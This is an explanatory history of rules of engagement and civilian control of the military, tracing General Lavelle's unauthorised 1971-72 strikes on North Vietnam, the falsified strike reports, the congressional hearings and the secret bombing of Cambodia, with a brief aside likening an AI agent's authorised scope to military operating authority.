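# How public exposure of unauthorised military activity changes rules of engagement and civilian control

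## What are rules of engagement, and when is an operation unauthorised?

Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where, against what and how a military force may use weapons. Governments issue them so that a captain or pilot who cannot reach headquarters still acts within national policy. They usually permit less than the law of war does, and most are secret. When a newspaper, whistleblower or legislature reveals that a force went beyond its orders, new rules tend to follow. These may define what the force can do or only add prohibitions. Some lapse within months, and they do not always give civilians more power over the military.

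At Bunker Hill in 1775, an American officer supposedly told his men not to shoot until they saw the whites of the enemy's eyes. A textbook chapter, *Rules of Engagement*, treats this order as an early example of a rule of engagement. Modern rules reflect law, tactics and politics. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, they may put certain targets or weapons off limits to avoid escalation or influence world opinion, even where the law would allow an attack. The manual lists media coverage of an operation among the political concerns, so publicity can shape the rules before any scandal.

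Countries differ on whether commanders may take an action that their rules of engagement do not mention. Under the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified guide by officers from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, a commander must assume that he has no authority for such an action, except in self-defence. By contrast, the text of the 2005 US standing rules that the Department of Defense (2023) released under the Freedom of Information Act allows commanders to use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a rule restricts it or reserves it to a higher level. If neither force's rules mention a particular strike, it could therefore be authorised in one force and unauthorised in the other.

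US unit commanders always keep the right to respond in self-defence to a hostile act, meaning an attack, or to demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. The *Operational Law Handbook* adds that "imminent" need not mean immediate, and that personnel at any level may judge whether force is imminent. A general can therefore widen the rule in practice, without changing its wording, by identifying hostile intent earlier than before.

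### From Washington to the cockpit

The US air war in Southeast Asia shows how rules of engagement pass from civilian officials to aircrews. *Rules of Engagement November 1969* (Elder and Melly, 1973), a top-secret Air Force history that was later declassified, traces this process. Elder and Melly, both captains, worked from records at their local headquarters, so their history is a good source on the text of orders but a weaker one on the motives of officials in Washington.

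The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, sent messages called air operating authorities, which gave permission for a kind of operation. Each message specified the permitted aircraft, purpose, area and dates. Pacific Command, the headquarters for the whole region, consulted its subordinate commanders and turned these permissions into detailed operation orders, including one for Laos and one for eastern Cambodia. Seventh Air Force, which ran the Air Force's part of the war, then passed the rules to its flying units. For years planners and crews had to check at least four basic documents, plus the messages that amended them. On 6 December 1971 Seventh Air Force combined the rules for all areas in a single document, Operation Order 71-17.

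Civilians had authority over the Joint Chiefs and used it. In April 1971 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer, asked for wider authority to attack North Vietnamese MiG fighters, and Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, refused. Through that spring and into the summer, Laird also turned down every request for a one-time pre-emptive strike on the air defences south of the 20th parallel. In Laos, the US ambassador in Vientiane had to approve targets, and in the northernmost zone, next to China, crews could not return ground fire without the embassy's approval.

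Lower levels of command could tighten the rules but never loosen them. Seventh Air Force tightened them in Cambodia by raising the approval level, which is the lowest rank or office that may authorise a given action. Cambodian officers flew with the American controllers who directed strikes, and at first these officers could approve a target on the spot. Later Seventh Air Force required its own control centre to approve every strike on a built-up area, and the Cambodian officer in the aircraft could only recommend one.

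Today's US rules keep this one-way principle. The secretary of defense approves the standing rules, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues them. Commanders at every level may restrict what the secretary has approved, but the Department of Defense text also requires them to notify the secretary when they do.

At Udorn air base in Thailand, the 432d Tactical Reconnaissance Wing held a two-hour session, usually every week, in which a strike pilot taught the rules and gave a 50-question exam. Each pilot took the exam on arrival and again every quarter. Pilots were to abandon a mission rather than risk a violation, whatever the controller on the scene told them. The testing was a safeguard, but it was also a sign of how much the rules had grown. Elder and Melly describe the rules as "not a set easily committed to memory". Orders could also be written for readers who already knew a good deal.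 The paragraph on rules of engagement in a December 1972 message from Moorer's files, published by the State Department, is a single sentence stating that current operating authorities apply.

### Four things people call unauthorised

An operation is unauthorised if it falls outside the authority its commander held, whether or not it broke the law. People use the word more broadly in public debate, so this section distinguishes four situations.

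- A commander breaks a clear order. In 1972 General John Lavelle, head of Seventh Air Force, lost his command over an accusation that he had ordered 28 raids on North Vietnam against White House rules.
- A commander reads an unclear order broadly. In August 1971 General Creighton Abrams, the US commander in Vietnam, advised that escort aircraft could hit any identifiable part of an air-defence complex that had fired or been activated.
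- Superiors approve an operation in secret and deny it in public. President Nixon had B-52s bomb Cambodia from 1969 while official reports placed the strikes in South Vietnam.
- Someone approves an operation without having the power to. Abrams personally authorised a strike on the Moc Chau radar site in North Vietnam on 5 January 1972, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes*.

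Protective reaction strikes were US air strikes of 1970–72, permitted only when North Vietnamese defences fired at, or were activated against, US aircraft. In February 1970 Abrams told Seventh Air Force that its aircraft could attack only the particular weapons that had fired first. In his advice of August 1971, he argued that the defences supported one another so closely that looking for the site responsible put crews in unacceptable danger. His military reasoning is plausible, but that does not settle whether his authority allowed for it. Cole and colleagues would not leave that question to the commander, who must seek clarification from above immediately if he finds his rules unclear.

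The crews who struck the radar at Moc Chau had an order from the most senior American officer in the country, but he did not have the authority to give it. The Joint Chiefs learned of the strike from a wing's message that called it a "special mission", and they immediately asked for details. In his reply, which Elder and Melly reproduce, Moorer accepted the logic of the request for wider powers but repeated that radars of this type were "not authorized to be attacked at any time" unless they were approved targets in a special operation. He also repeated that flights north of the 20th parallel needed the Joint Chiefs' approval except in immediate pursuit of hostile aircraft.

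The secret bombing of Cambodia does not fit the definition of an unauthorised operation well, because the crews flew on the president's orders. The administration hid the bombing from the public and most of Congress, and rewording the pilots' instructions would not have changed that. Clearer rules of engagement might well have settled the argument over protective reaction, however.

Unauthorised is also different from unlawful. An enemy radar in wartime is ordinarily a lawful target, but US rules prohibited attacking the one at Moc Chau. A government can also order something that the law of armed conflict forbids, and Cole and colleagues note that policy direction does not give troops legal authority to use force outside the law. Troops' actions have to be both authorised and lawful. US land-warfare doctrine, in *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, requires soldiers and marines to follow that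 law in all operations, as well as any further limits in their rules of engagement.

The distinction came up again in March 2026, when a US submarine sank the Iranian frigate *Dena* off Sri Lanka during the war with Iran. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had said that the United States was fighting without "stupid" rules of engagement. In WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026), the former Navy lawyer Mark Nevitt argued that the sinking was still lawful, because an enemy warship in international waters is a military target even if it is unarmed, and the submarine did not have to warn it. He thought the order had probably come from Hegseth and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but he no longer holds a security clearance and could not confirm it. An outsider could therefore assess whether the sinking was lawful from known facts, but would have needed to see the orders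 to know whether it was authorised.

The definition depends on permission, so it also covers operations without a pilot. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions in other computer systems. Its authorised scope is the set of systems, data and actions it has permission to use for the task, and is roughly equivalent to an air force's operating authority. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains that US policy requires the people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow rules of engagement.

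### Tighter rules and better-defined rules

A tighter rule permits fewer actions than before or requires approval from a higher level. A better-defined rule is one whose text settles more cases without a further ruling from a superior. The two are easy to confuse after a scandal, when officials promise "clear" new limits. Take an invented rule for a harbour patrol:

- Original: a patrol boat may fire on a vessel that approaches the harbour in a threatening manner.
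- Tighter: a patrol boat may fire on a vessel that approaches the harbour in a threatening manner, but only with the fleet commander's approval.
- Better defined: a patrol boat may fire on a vessel that comes within 500 metres of the harbour wall after two radio warnings and a flare.

Under the tighter version, the boat's captain still does not know what "threatening" means, and he now has to radio an admiral, who may not know either. Under the better-defined version, he has answers to most of his questions in advance, which could lead him to fire on a vessel he would previously have let pass.

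A rule's strictness doesn't depend on how clearly it is defined. In December 1969 Laird ordered that any request for a "politically sensitive" operation come with answers to a list of questions about its risks, costs and alternatives. The order tightened control but was vague. The Joint Chiefs quoted him as counting domestic repercussions and possible bad publicity among the sensitivities, so few air planners could have said in advance which targets would qualify. The May 1970 rules for Cambodia, by contrast, were well defined but very permissive. They created a class of roads and waterways with no friendly people, traffic or dwellings along them, and crews could attack targets or suspected targets up to 1,000 metres to either side without asking permission.

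Sometimes one amendment made a rule both tighter and more exact. The first Cambodian rules allowed a strike on a listed cultural site if the Cambodian army requested it and validated the target. Within two weeks, a new text forbade any strike within 1,000 metres of such a site and required aircraft to leave the area rather than return fire. In part of Laos, crews could attack within 500 metres of an inhabited village only if they took fire from it. An amendment of October 1971 added that the fire had to come from weapons of 14.5 millimetres or larger, though a pilot under fire still had to judge the size of the gun.

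An incident does not always call for more rules. In September 1970 the US command in Vietnam counted seven cases in just over two weeks of American aircraft killing or injuring friendly Vietnamese civilians. Its commander argued that the rules were already clear and that more restrictions could endanger crews, so he called for more careful checking of targets instead.

### Disclosure and civilian control

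Disclosure is the moment an operation becomes known outside the chain of command. It can come from reporters. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times*, who exposed the My Lai massacre in 1969, also wrote about the Lavelle case, on which Congress held hearings. A whistleblower may go to a newspaper or directly to a legislator. Officials sometimes disclose an operation themselves, as Hegseth did with the *Dena*. Legislators can also publish the rules. One US senator had a formerly secret Air Force history, *Evolution of the Rules of Engagement for Southeast Asia*, printed in the *Congressional Record*. He complained that civilians had restrained the air force too much, so publicity does not always push towards restraint.

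The public usually learns of an operation long before it learns which rules governed it. According to Cole and colleagues, governments generally classify the rules of engagement for real operations at the same level as the operation order. Early in a scandal, the public therefore mostly has to take an official's word for what the rules allowed, and that official may be the one who approved the operation.

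Civilian control is the power of elected and appointed civilians to set, know and enforce the limits on military action. A civilian can have one part of this power without the others. Laird set limits in 1971 by refusing requests, but this gave him no information about what aircraft were doing over North Vietnam. Hersh made a similar point about enforcement, writing that the Lavelle case raised "grave questions" about the administration's control of the air war.

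Civilians sometimes want more force. By Moorer's account, Nixon asked in June 1970 for air planners to be as imaginative as possible in Cambodia. At the end of 1969, G. McMurtrie Godley, the ambassador in Laos, pressed to bomb supply routes in a buffer zone along the North Vietnamese border, where every strike needed the Joint Chiefs' approval. Laird was reluctant to grant broader authority. Godley argued that the risks were worth taking to destroy the ammunition and supplies passing through each day, and he obtained a special operating zone inside the buffer, at first only until 28 February 1970.

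## What happened to the rules after the unauthorised bombing of North Vietnam?

General John Lavelle took command of Seventh Air Force on 1 August 1971. Under him, its aircraft bombed airfields, radars, missiles and trucks in North Vietnam that the rules of engagement, as his superiors read them, did not let him attack. A sergeant wrote to a senator about the bombing, and Washington recalled Lavelle on 23 March 1972. Washington began to loosen the rules on 1 April because North Vietnam had invaded the South, which had little to do with the exposure of Lavelle's bombing. By 9 May, American aircraft could bomb almost all of North Vietnam.

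### The rule and the radars

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam on 1 November 1968 but kept photographing it from the air. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle* (2006), the North Vietnamese shot down a reconnaissance aircraft less than a month later, and armed fighters began to escort the flights. At first, the escorts could make protective reaction strikes only south of the 19th parallel and only on weapons that had fired. Elder and Melly's *Rules of Engagement* dates the next change to 1 April 1970, when Pacific Command moved the line to the 20th parallel for sites that fired at manned reconnaissance flights.

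The wording at the centre of the Lavelle case comes from a Joint Chiefs message of 29 June 1970. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, read out its terms at a hearing in 1972, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Unauthorized Bombing of Military Targets in North Vietnam*. Fighters could strike any missile or anti-aircraft site below the 20th parallel that "fired at or was activated against" American aircraft on missions over Laos or North Vietnam, but they had to respond at once and could not come back later to retaliate.

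In 1970 a pilot could tell when a missile site had activated against him. Each site tracked its target with a radar that the Americans called Fan Song. Equipment in the cockpit detected the radar beam and sounded a tone in the pilot's headset, which gave him several seconds to dodge or attack before the missile launched.

In late 1971 the North Vietnamese took that warning away by linking, or "netting", their long-range search radars to the missile sites. The search radars, which cockpit equipment could not detect, could then track an aircraft and pass its position to the missile crew. The crew switched on its Fan Song radar only at launch, when the pilot had almost no time left. On 6 January 1972 General Abrams described the tactic in a message to Admiral John McCain, the head of Pacific Command, with copies to Admiral Moorer and Ryan. Abrams believed the Air Force had lost two fighters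 to it in December. Clodfelter (2026), in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, treats this message as central to the case for Lavelle because it shows that his superiors knew how the threat had changed.

Because the radars were linked, the phrase "activated against" could mean two things, and Lavelle explained both to the House subcommittee. Either a crew had to know that a site had activated against them, or the whole network counted as activated whenever an American aircraft was over North Vietnam, since the search radars were always on. Lavelle chose the second meaning, under which the condition was always met and the rule no longer limited strikes on air defences below the 20th parallel.

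Lavelle's reading of the rules was possible but probably not what the Joint Chiefs had meant. On 26 January 1972 Moorer wrote that crews could fire at the fire-control radars of missile and gun sites when those radars were activated against friendly aircraft, which suggests he thought of activation as something an individual site did. He did not mention linked radars, although Abrams had described them to him less than three weeks earlier. When a congressman asked whether crews had to find that they were under fire before they could react, Lavelle conceded, "I am sure that was the intent."

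### Refusals and encouragement

While Laird was turning down requests for wider authority in 1971, senior officers were urging commanders to get more out of the authority they had. In late July, a week before Lavelle took over, Moorer told McCain of Laird's latest ruling that existing authorities were adequate, and added that he was certain McCain would "continue to take full advantage of current authorities". McCain then urged Abrams to make maximum use of protective reaction, because requests for retaliatory strikes had "consistently been denied". A commander could take these messages literally or as a hint that nobody would look closely.

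Washington also lifted the restrictions for a few days at a time. In September 1971 Seventh Air Force flew about 200 sorties against three fuel depots, and between 26 and 30 December it flew about 1,000 more against a wider set of targets. The day after the December operation ended, many of the same kinds of target were off limits again. Lavelle told the House subcommittee that the written orders for these short campaigns were quite clear, whereas the standing rules required judgement.

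The evidence that superiors promised to overlook breaches is weaker than the evidence that they applied pressure. In early December 1971 commanders met in Honolulu. By Clodfelter's account, Lieutenant General John Vogt, speaking for Moorer, told them to apply the rules more aggressively and to raise the number of escorts from two to 16, and that the Joint Chiefs would not question their aiming points. *Rules of Engagement* supports part of this account, reporting that after a conference on 4 December McCain advised commanders to enlarge the escorts and "maximize protective reaction" against the MiG threat. Lavelle was not at the meeting and heard about Vogt's remarks from his deputy.

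Lavelle also said that Laird had told him privately in Saigon to interpret the rules liberally and had promised to back him. Clodfelter dates this conversation to early November, and Air & Space Forces Magazine dates it to 8 December. Moorer, McCain and Abrams testified that they knew of nothing that would have led Lavelle to read the rules as he did. Laird was standing by to appear before the House subcommittee on 12 June 1972, but it heard only Ryan and Lavelle that day.

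Accounts also conflict over the first strikes on the Air Force's list, which hit the airfields at Dong Hoi and Quan Lang on 7 and 8 November 1971. Moorer was in Vietnam at the time. Lavelle said that Moorer had advised him to attack Quan Lang, and Moorer denied telling him to plan the strike in advance. Before the Senate, Ryan condemned both raids as preplanned, but Clodfelter writes that Ryan's complaint at the time of the raids was about poor bombing.

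### Dong Hoi and the report form

On 23 January 1972 American intelligence concluded that MiGs were flying from Hanoi to Dong Hoi, just north of the demilitarised zone, to attack a B-52 that night. Lavelle ordered a strike on the airfield and directed it from his command post. He planned it in advance but called it protective reaction. His fighters cut the runway and, in Lavelle's words, "got in and got out before they were awake". The lead pilot radioed that he had hit the target and met no enemy reaction.

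Lavelle heard the radio call and told his staff that they could not report "no reaction". He later said that the enemy's radars had reacted and that he should have told his operations chief, Major General Alton Slay, to have the crews report hostile radar. Slay gave a cruder instruction to the 432d Tactical Reconnaissance Wing at Udorn. The wing's commander, Colonel Charles Gabriel, testified that Slay told him to report a reaction every time, whether or not there had been one.

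The wing's intelligence staff then had to complete a form called the OPREP-4, which fed a computer database. The form's options for enemy reaction were missiles, anti-aircraft artillery, small arms and MiGs, but not radar activation, so the analysts entered artillery fire. Lavelle said he had never seen the form before the investigation, and Slay doubted that anyone above the rank of sergeant ever looked at it.

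Two days after the strike, Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at Udorn, questioned the crew of a reconnaissance aircraft. They told him that nobody had shot at them but that they had orders to report hostile fire. Franks went to his supervisor, who told him to make up the details and "make it look real". The officer in charge confirmed the order. Franks wrote that the crew had met 10 to 15 rounds of 23-millimetre fire.

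The missing box explains why analysts reported radar activity as gunfire, but not why they also changed the targets in their reports. Ryan told the closed session of the House hearing that four missions, three on 25 February and one on 4 March, had hit trucks or a missile transporter and fuel drums. The wing had reported all of them as strikes on anti-aircraft sites. It then sent Slay a separate eyes-only message listing what the aircraft had actually hit.

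Lavelle defended the attacks. He said the trucks carried generators, fuel and other equipment for missiles that were being held near the Ban Karai Pass until bad weather could cover their move into Laos. By his estimate they were 7 to 10 miles inside North Vietnam. His aircraft could have attacked them freely on the Laotian side, but the jungle hid them there. Because the convoys did not fire on reconnaissance aircraft, the escorts had no ordinary ground for protective reaction.

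Lavelle did observe some limits. His aircraft photographed 55 to 60 tanks about 11 miles north of the demilitarised zone, and his men wanted to bomb them before they moved south. He refused because he could find no reading of the rules that covered tanks.

### From the sergeant's letter to Moorer's message

Franks wrote to Senator Harold Hughes of Iowa, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, rather than complain to the wing's inspector general, who was also the deputy wing commander and sometimes sat in on the debriefings. Hughes removed Franks's name from the letter and gave it to Senator Stuart Symington, who sent it to the secretary of the Air Force with a covering letter dated 6 March. Ryan received it on 8 March and the next day sent the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Louis Wilson, to Southeast Asia.

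The strikes stopped before anyone issued a new order. When Wilson showed Lavelle the false reports, Lavelle asked three officers to find a way to continue the missions while reporting them accurately. They could not, because the form that had helped to disguise the strikes left no way to report them honestly. Lavelle called the missions off between 9 and 11 March, depending on the account.

Wilson's investigation identified 28 missions, or about 147 sorties, between 8 November and 8 March, a period in which Seventh Air Force flew roughly 25,000 sorties. Lavelle thought there had been about 20 missions. Clodfelter writes that two of the 28 were attacks on heavy artillery on 16 and 17 February that President Nixon had approved. If so, the official list overstated the number of unauthorised missions. The numbers are small for what *Newsweek* would call Lavelle's private war, but 28 missions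 in four months were too many to be accidental.

Moorer sent his message to McCain and Abrams, with a copy to Lavelle, on 21 March, two days before Wilson confirmed the allegations to Ryan. He wrote that the growing number of protective reaction strikes since 1 January had drawn high-level interest in Washington and "increasing attention from the press". Crews were to understand that they could react "only repeat only" when enemy defences fired at friendly forces or were activated against them. On 24 March Abrams told Lavelle to make sure all crews were thoroughly briefed.

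The Joint Chiefs had set the same two conditions in June 1970. Moorer did not say whether linked radars counted as activation, although whether Lavelle had followed the rules depended on that question. An officer who shared Lavelle's interpretation on 20 March could still have held it on 22 March, though he would have known that acting on it was now dangerous. The message made commanders more careful but did not clarify the rule. It also reversed Moorer's earlier tone. On 26 January he had praised the Dong Hoi raid as one of "several highly successful protective reaction strikes", though he may have believed the false report that the enemy had fired.

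Public outrage could not have prompted the message, because the public did not yet know about the unauthorised bombing. On 7 April the Air Force announced that Lavelle had retired "for personal and health reasons". Representative Otis Pike asked for an inquiry on 4 May, Ryan admitted on 15 May that he had relieved Lavelle of command, and the *New York Times* reported the unauthorised bombing in June.

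But reporters were already asking about the raids. On 8 March, according to a press report that Pike cited, the US command's chief information officer in Saigon said he would no longer give out the number of missions or aircraft. Ryan also told his superiors about Franks's letter on the day it arrived. Press interest and the letter to two senators are therefore both plausible causes of Moorer's message. Elder and Melly quote only part of the message, and in that part Moorer mentions the press but not the inquiry.

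### How much of the change did exposure cause?

The rules changed several times in 1972. Most of these dates come from *Rules of Engagement*.

| Date in 1972 | Change | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Crews may fire anti-radar missiles at search radars outside the Hanoi–Haiphong region when hostile MiGs are airborne, until 1 May | Commanders' requests and an expected offensive |
| 5 or 7 February | Aircraft may strike the northern part of the demilitarised zone, with no public announcement | Expected offensive |
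| 21 March | Moorer repeats the existing conditions for protective reaction | Press and official attention |
| 1 April | Aircraft may strike up to 25 nautical miles north of the demilitarised zone | Invasion of 29–30 March |
| 4 April | The limit moves to the 18th parallel | Invasion |
| 9 April | The limit moves to the 19th parallel | Invasion |
| 9 May | Offensive operations may cover all of North Vietnam except a zone along the Chinese border | Invasion, and Nixon's decision to mine Haiphong harbour |

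Exposure can account for only one row of the table, and the wording of the rule in that row stayed the same. The invasion across the demilitarised zone explains what followed much better, and Washington knew about it independently of the Lavelle case. Laird had refused most requests for broader authority over the previous year, but when McCain sent a strong plea for it on 1 April, he got an answer the same day.

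Exposure may have delayed a loosening of the rules. Abrams and McCain kept asking for more authority through February and March, but the chairman had just warned them about the press, so he was unlikely to grant it. They had already failed to get it before Franks's letter reached the Pentagon, however, so any delay the letter caused can have lasted only from about 8 March to 1 April.

By June, the rule at issue in the Lavelle case no longer existed. Pike asked Ryan whether the rules of engagement would now permit everything Lavelle had done, and Ryan agreed that this was substantially correct. False reports were still not permitted, and Ryan told the subcommittee that they had been a definite part of his decision to remove Lavelle.

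The strike on the Moc Chau radar on 5 January is a useful comparison because the military dealt with it internally. Seventh Air Force accurately reported what it had hit. Moorer then issued a reminder that such radars were off limits, but three weeks after the strike the Joint Chiefs adopted a more exact rule that allowed attacks on them under stated conditions. The leak to Congress was followed only by a repetition of the old rule. The expected offensive also influenced the January change, so the comparison does not prove that honest reporting caused it.

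Exposure had a clearer effect on Air Force reporting and investigations. Deremer (1996), in *Leadership Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, an article in an Air Force journal, describes an October 1972 message telling all units that false reporting was unlawful and that any order to compromise integrity was "not a lawful order". An analyst in Franks's position could now cite the message when refusing such an order. The military's inspectors general also began to report to the civilian secretaries of their services instead of to the uniformed chiefs. This might have helped complaints get past the generals, but Deremer does not say whether a wing's deputy commander could still serve as its inspector.

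The Senate committee also put an indefinite hold on the promotions of about 160 Air Force officers, and Lavelle and 22 others faced court-martial charges. Deremer writes that none of the threatened action against these officers was carried out. The committee's chairman dropped his inquiry in August 1973, after evidence emerged that officials had falsified records of other secret bombing for years before Lavelle arrived. He said witnesses had led him to believe that falsification was rare enough to justify forcing Lavelle out of the service.

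### The hearings

The House subcommittee had trouble finding out what the rules were. Its staff asked for a copy and received a summary, because the Defense Department considered the full text too secret for members of the Armed Services Committee. Pike called it ridiculous to try to settle the matter without the document, especially as the rules were already obsolete. Ryan read out the parts he considered relevant in the closed afternoon session.

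Ryan's main objection, which applied however "activated" was defined, was that commanders had briefed crews before take-off to hit a target "whether any reaction came or not". Moorer later made a similar point to the Senate, saying that crews could study an airfield's defences and plan how to respond to an attack, but should fly on to other targets in Laos if nobody attacked them. Lavelle answered that the enemy always reacted, because its radars were always on. He also thought it too dangerous to send aircraft in as bait, which he said the Navy did, or to leave crews to work out an attack after the shooting had started.

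Several members took Lavelle's side. William Dickinson of Alabama blamed "these crazy rules for this crazy war" and said that he would have done exactly what Lavelle had done. John Hunt of New Jersey wished for a few more officers like him. The chairman, Edward Hébert, praised both generals and was relaxed about the false reports, saying that if Congress expelled every member who told a lie, there would be no congressmen left. These members treated the exposure as a reason to criticise the restrictions and showed little interest in enforcing them.

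Pike asked who else had known. Lavelle replied that Abrams had known about some of the strikes in advance but could not have known about the false reports. Ryan had passed the claim about the strikes on to Laird but had never asked Abrams about it. Ryan cited Laird's statement that Abrams denied giving Lavelle authority to strike. Pike pointed out that this did not answer whether Abrams had known.

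The Senate Armed Services Committee held longer hearings from 11 to 28 September and was less forgiving. Abrams testified that Lavelle had "acted against the rules". The same committee was considering Abrams for Army chief of staff and Moorer for a second term as chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Both men therefore had a reason to distance themselves from Lavelle, though this doesn't prove that they lied. On 6 October the committee voted 14–2 against retiring Lavelle as a lieutenant general. He stayed a major general, two grades below his rank in Saigon, but kept a four-star general's pension.

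### Nixon's instructions

White House recordings later showed that Nixon privately wanted a looser rule than the one he defended in public. On 2 February 1972 he told Moorer and Laird that he wanted to be sure they were interpreting protective reaction "very, very broadly". The next day he met Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador to South Vietnam. Bunker explained on Abrams's behalf that it was too late to attack a missile site once its radar had locked on.

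Nixon told Bunker to expand protective reaction "to mean preventive reaction where a SAM [surface-to-air missile] site is concerned". Abrams could hit the sites but was not to announce it, and if word got out he was to call the strikes ordinary protective reaction. Nixon was about to visit China and wanted no publicity about bombing before he returned.

Aloysius Casey, a retired Air Force general, and his son Patrick, a lawyer, published long extracts from the tapes in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2007. They overstated the case in arguing that Nixon had unequivocally authorised Lavelle's strikes in February and March. They acknowledge that the public record contains no direct evidence that Bunker passed on Nixon's instruction. Nixon spoke of missile sites, which might cover missiles on transporters but does not obviously cover trucks. He also gave the instruction 11 days after Dong Hoi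 and almost three months after the first disputed raids, so for the earlier raids the Caseys have to rely on the approval of senior officers. At the House hearing Lavelle relied on his own interpretation and did not mention an order from the president.

The tapes are better evidence about Nixon than about Lavelle. Nixon changed a rule of engagement in conversation and told his ambassador to hide the change by keeping the rule's old name. Nearly seven weeks later, the most senior US military officer restated the old rule in writing. If Nixon's instruction reached Saigon, commanders there had a spoken rule that was looser than the written one.

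The tapes also weaken Deremer's suggestion, made before the Caseys published them, that the raids had undermined Kissinger's secret talks with North Vietnam because the North Vietnamese knew about the bombing and Kissinger did not. On 3 February Kissinger was in the room and suggested letting Abrams hit any missile site that had ever locked on to an American aircraft. He may not have known about each raid, but he knew that the president wanted more of them.

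After the House hearing, Nixon told Kissinger that he did not want Lavelle "made a goat" and complained that Laird had understood perfectly well what protective reaction meant. Kissinger thought the affair would blow over and advised him to "make a virtue of a necessity" by saying that the administration had taken corrective steps. On 29 June Nixon told reporters that the bombing had not been authorised and that it was proper to relieve Lavelle. He kept complaining in private about Lavelle's treatment until at least October, but he did not intervene.

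### The argument over Lavelle's rank

Lavelle died in 1979, still insisting that his actions had been authorised. The Pentagon, with President Obama's support, later asked the Senate to restore him to full general, but the Senate Armed Services Committee refused on 20 December 2010. William Webster, a former director of the FBI, began another review in 2011 with a committee of lawyers and historians. The review's May 2015 report found that Lavelle had served honourably before he became a four-star general, but made no such finding about his time in Vietnam. Congress followed this reasoning in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 and advanced him one grade, to lieutenant general.

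This history comes from Clodfelter, a retired National War College professor who wants Congress to restore Lavelle's fourth star. He gives the Webster committee's conclusion but little of its reasoning, so his account covers the case for Lavelle better than the case against him. He mainly objects that neither the Senate in 2010 nor Webster's committee examined essential documents that stayed classified until late 2015. An Air Force board that corrects military records recommended in Lavelle's favour in 2016, and Clodfelter writes that the Senate committee has not acted on the recommendation.

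Clodfelter is persuasive on some points. Abrams's message of 6 January shows that Lavelle did not invent the radar threat. Ryan told the Senate that the North Vietnamese had linked their radars since 1967, but said under questioning that he could not know whether they had developed the practice further by 1971. His answer is odd because he was chief of staff and had received Abrams's message. The Defense Department's general counsel, Fred Buzhardt, said in 1973 that investigators could prove the absence of enemy fire on only one mission, the Dong Hoi strike of 23 January. This seriously weakens the claim that all 28 missions broke the rules.

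Clodfelter is less convincing when he argues that Lavelle could not have meant to deceive anyone because accurate summaries of the raids went up through Abrams to Laird and Nixon. Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee is evidence against this for the missions against trucks. Ryan said that the accurate messages went to nobody outside Seventh Air Force. Pike asked Lavelle whether information about what his aircraft had hit went to anybody except a computer, and Lavelle answered, "No, sir." Lavelle also said at the hearing that whatever he personally told Abrams was accurate. His statements could both be true if he told Abrams about some strikes and not others, but then his superiors did not have the full account that Clodfelter describes.

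Deremer takes a position between Clodfelter's and Webster's. He accepts that Lavelle did not order false reports and that his crews faced a real danger, but thinks Lavelle was wrong to work around the rules. Deremer argues that Lavelle should have stopped the missions and demanded new rules, even outside the chain of command, although he would almost certainly have lost his job. Doing so would have put the question of linked radars directly to the people who could answer it. But it would also have left the B-52s and gunships over Laos with less protection while he waited, and Laird had already been refusing such requests for a year.

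### Did later commanders become more cautious?

In the short term, Lavelle stopped the strikes himself, Abrams ordered new briefings, and Ryan told commanders in the region that there would be no more activity of this kind. Clodfelter writes that about two weeks after the strikes stopped, a North Vietnamese missile shot down an American gunship and killed its 13 crew. Lavelle had feared this would happen if missiles got into Laos, but a single loss does not show that more strikes would have prevented it.

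There is very little evidence about the longer-term effects. Nixon predicted in June 1972 that Lavelle's removal would help prevent such activity in future, but neither Deremer nor Clodfelter shows that later commanders read their rules more narrowly. The months after the scandal are a poor test, because commanders had less reason to stretch the rules. Under the campaign that began on 10 May, Pacific Command could choose most fixed targets itself and only had to inform the Joint Chiefs, whereas in 1968 Washington had limited attacks on newly authorised targets to three a day.

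The affair also left ambitious officers without a clear lesson. Vogt, who succeeded Lavelle at Seventh Air Force, had by Clodfelter's account urged commanders in Honolulu to be more aggressive. Gabriel, whose wing had filed the false reports, later became Air Force chief of staff.

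## What did Congress put into law after secret operations were disclosed?

Lavelle's superiors could remove him, but the secret bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970 was President Nixon's own policy. Any new limit had to bind the president rather than the aircrews, so Congress had to impose it.

Between 1973 and 1991 Congress passed several laws on military force and covert action, but disclosure did not cause all of them. When the public learned of the secret raids on Cambodia, Congress had already cut off money for bombing the country and had nearly finished drafting the War Powers Resolution. Its laws on covert action followed particular disclosures more closely.

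### Two sets of records

Nixon authorised the bombing of Cambodia on 15 March 1969. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017) explains how the military hid it. Commanders briefed and launched the missions as strikes on South Vietnam, and a ground radar station guided the bombers across the border. On the afternoon before a mission, a courier brought the real targets in a plain envelope to Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa. His crews worked out the coordinates and sent them to the B-52s that night. Afterwards Knight burned every piece of paper that showed where the bombs had fallen, and the official report listed the original targets in South Vietnam.

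The pilots and navigators knew they were over Cambodia, but the rest of their crews and the secretary of the Air Force did not. The magazine counts 3,875 missions in 14 months. TIME's *More Revelations on Bombing* gives 3,630, with more than 100,000 tons of bombs.

The secrecy was aimed at Congress and the press, since the North Vietnamese knew about the raids as soon as the bombs fell. Kissinger later said the administration had meant to acknowledge the first strike once Cambodia or North Vietnam protested. Neither country protested. Laird supported the bombing but wanted it to be public.

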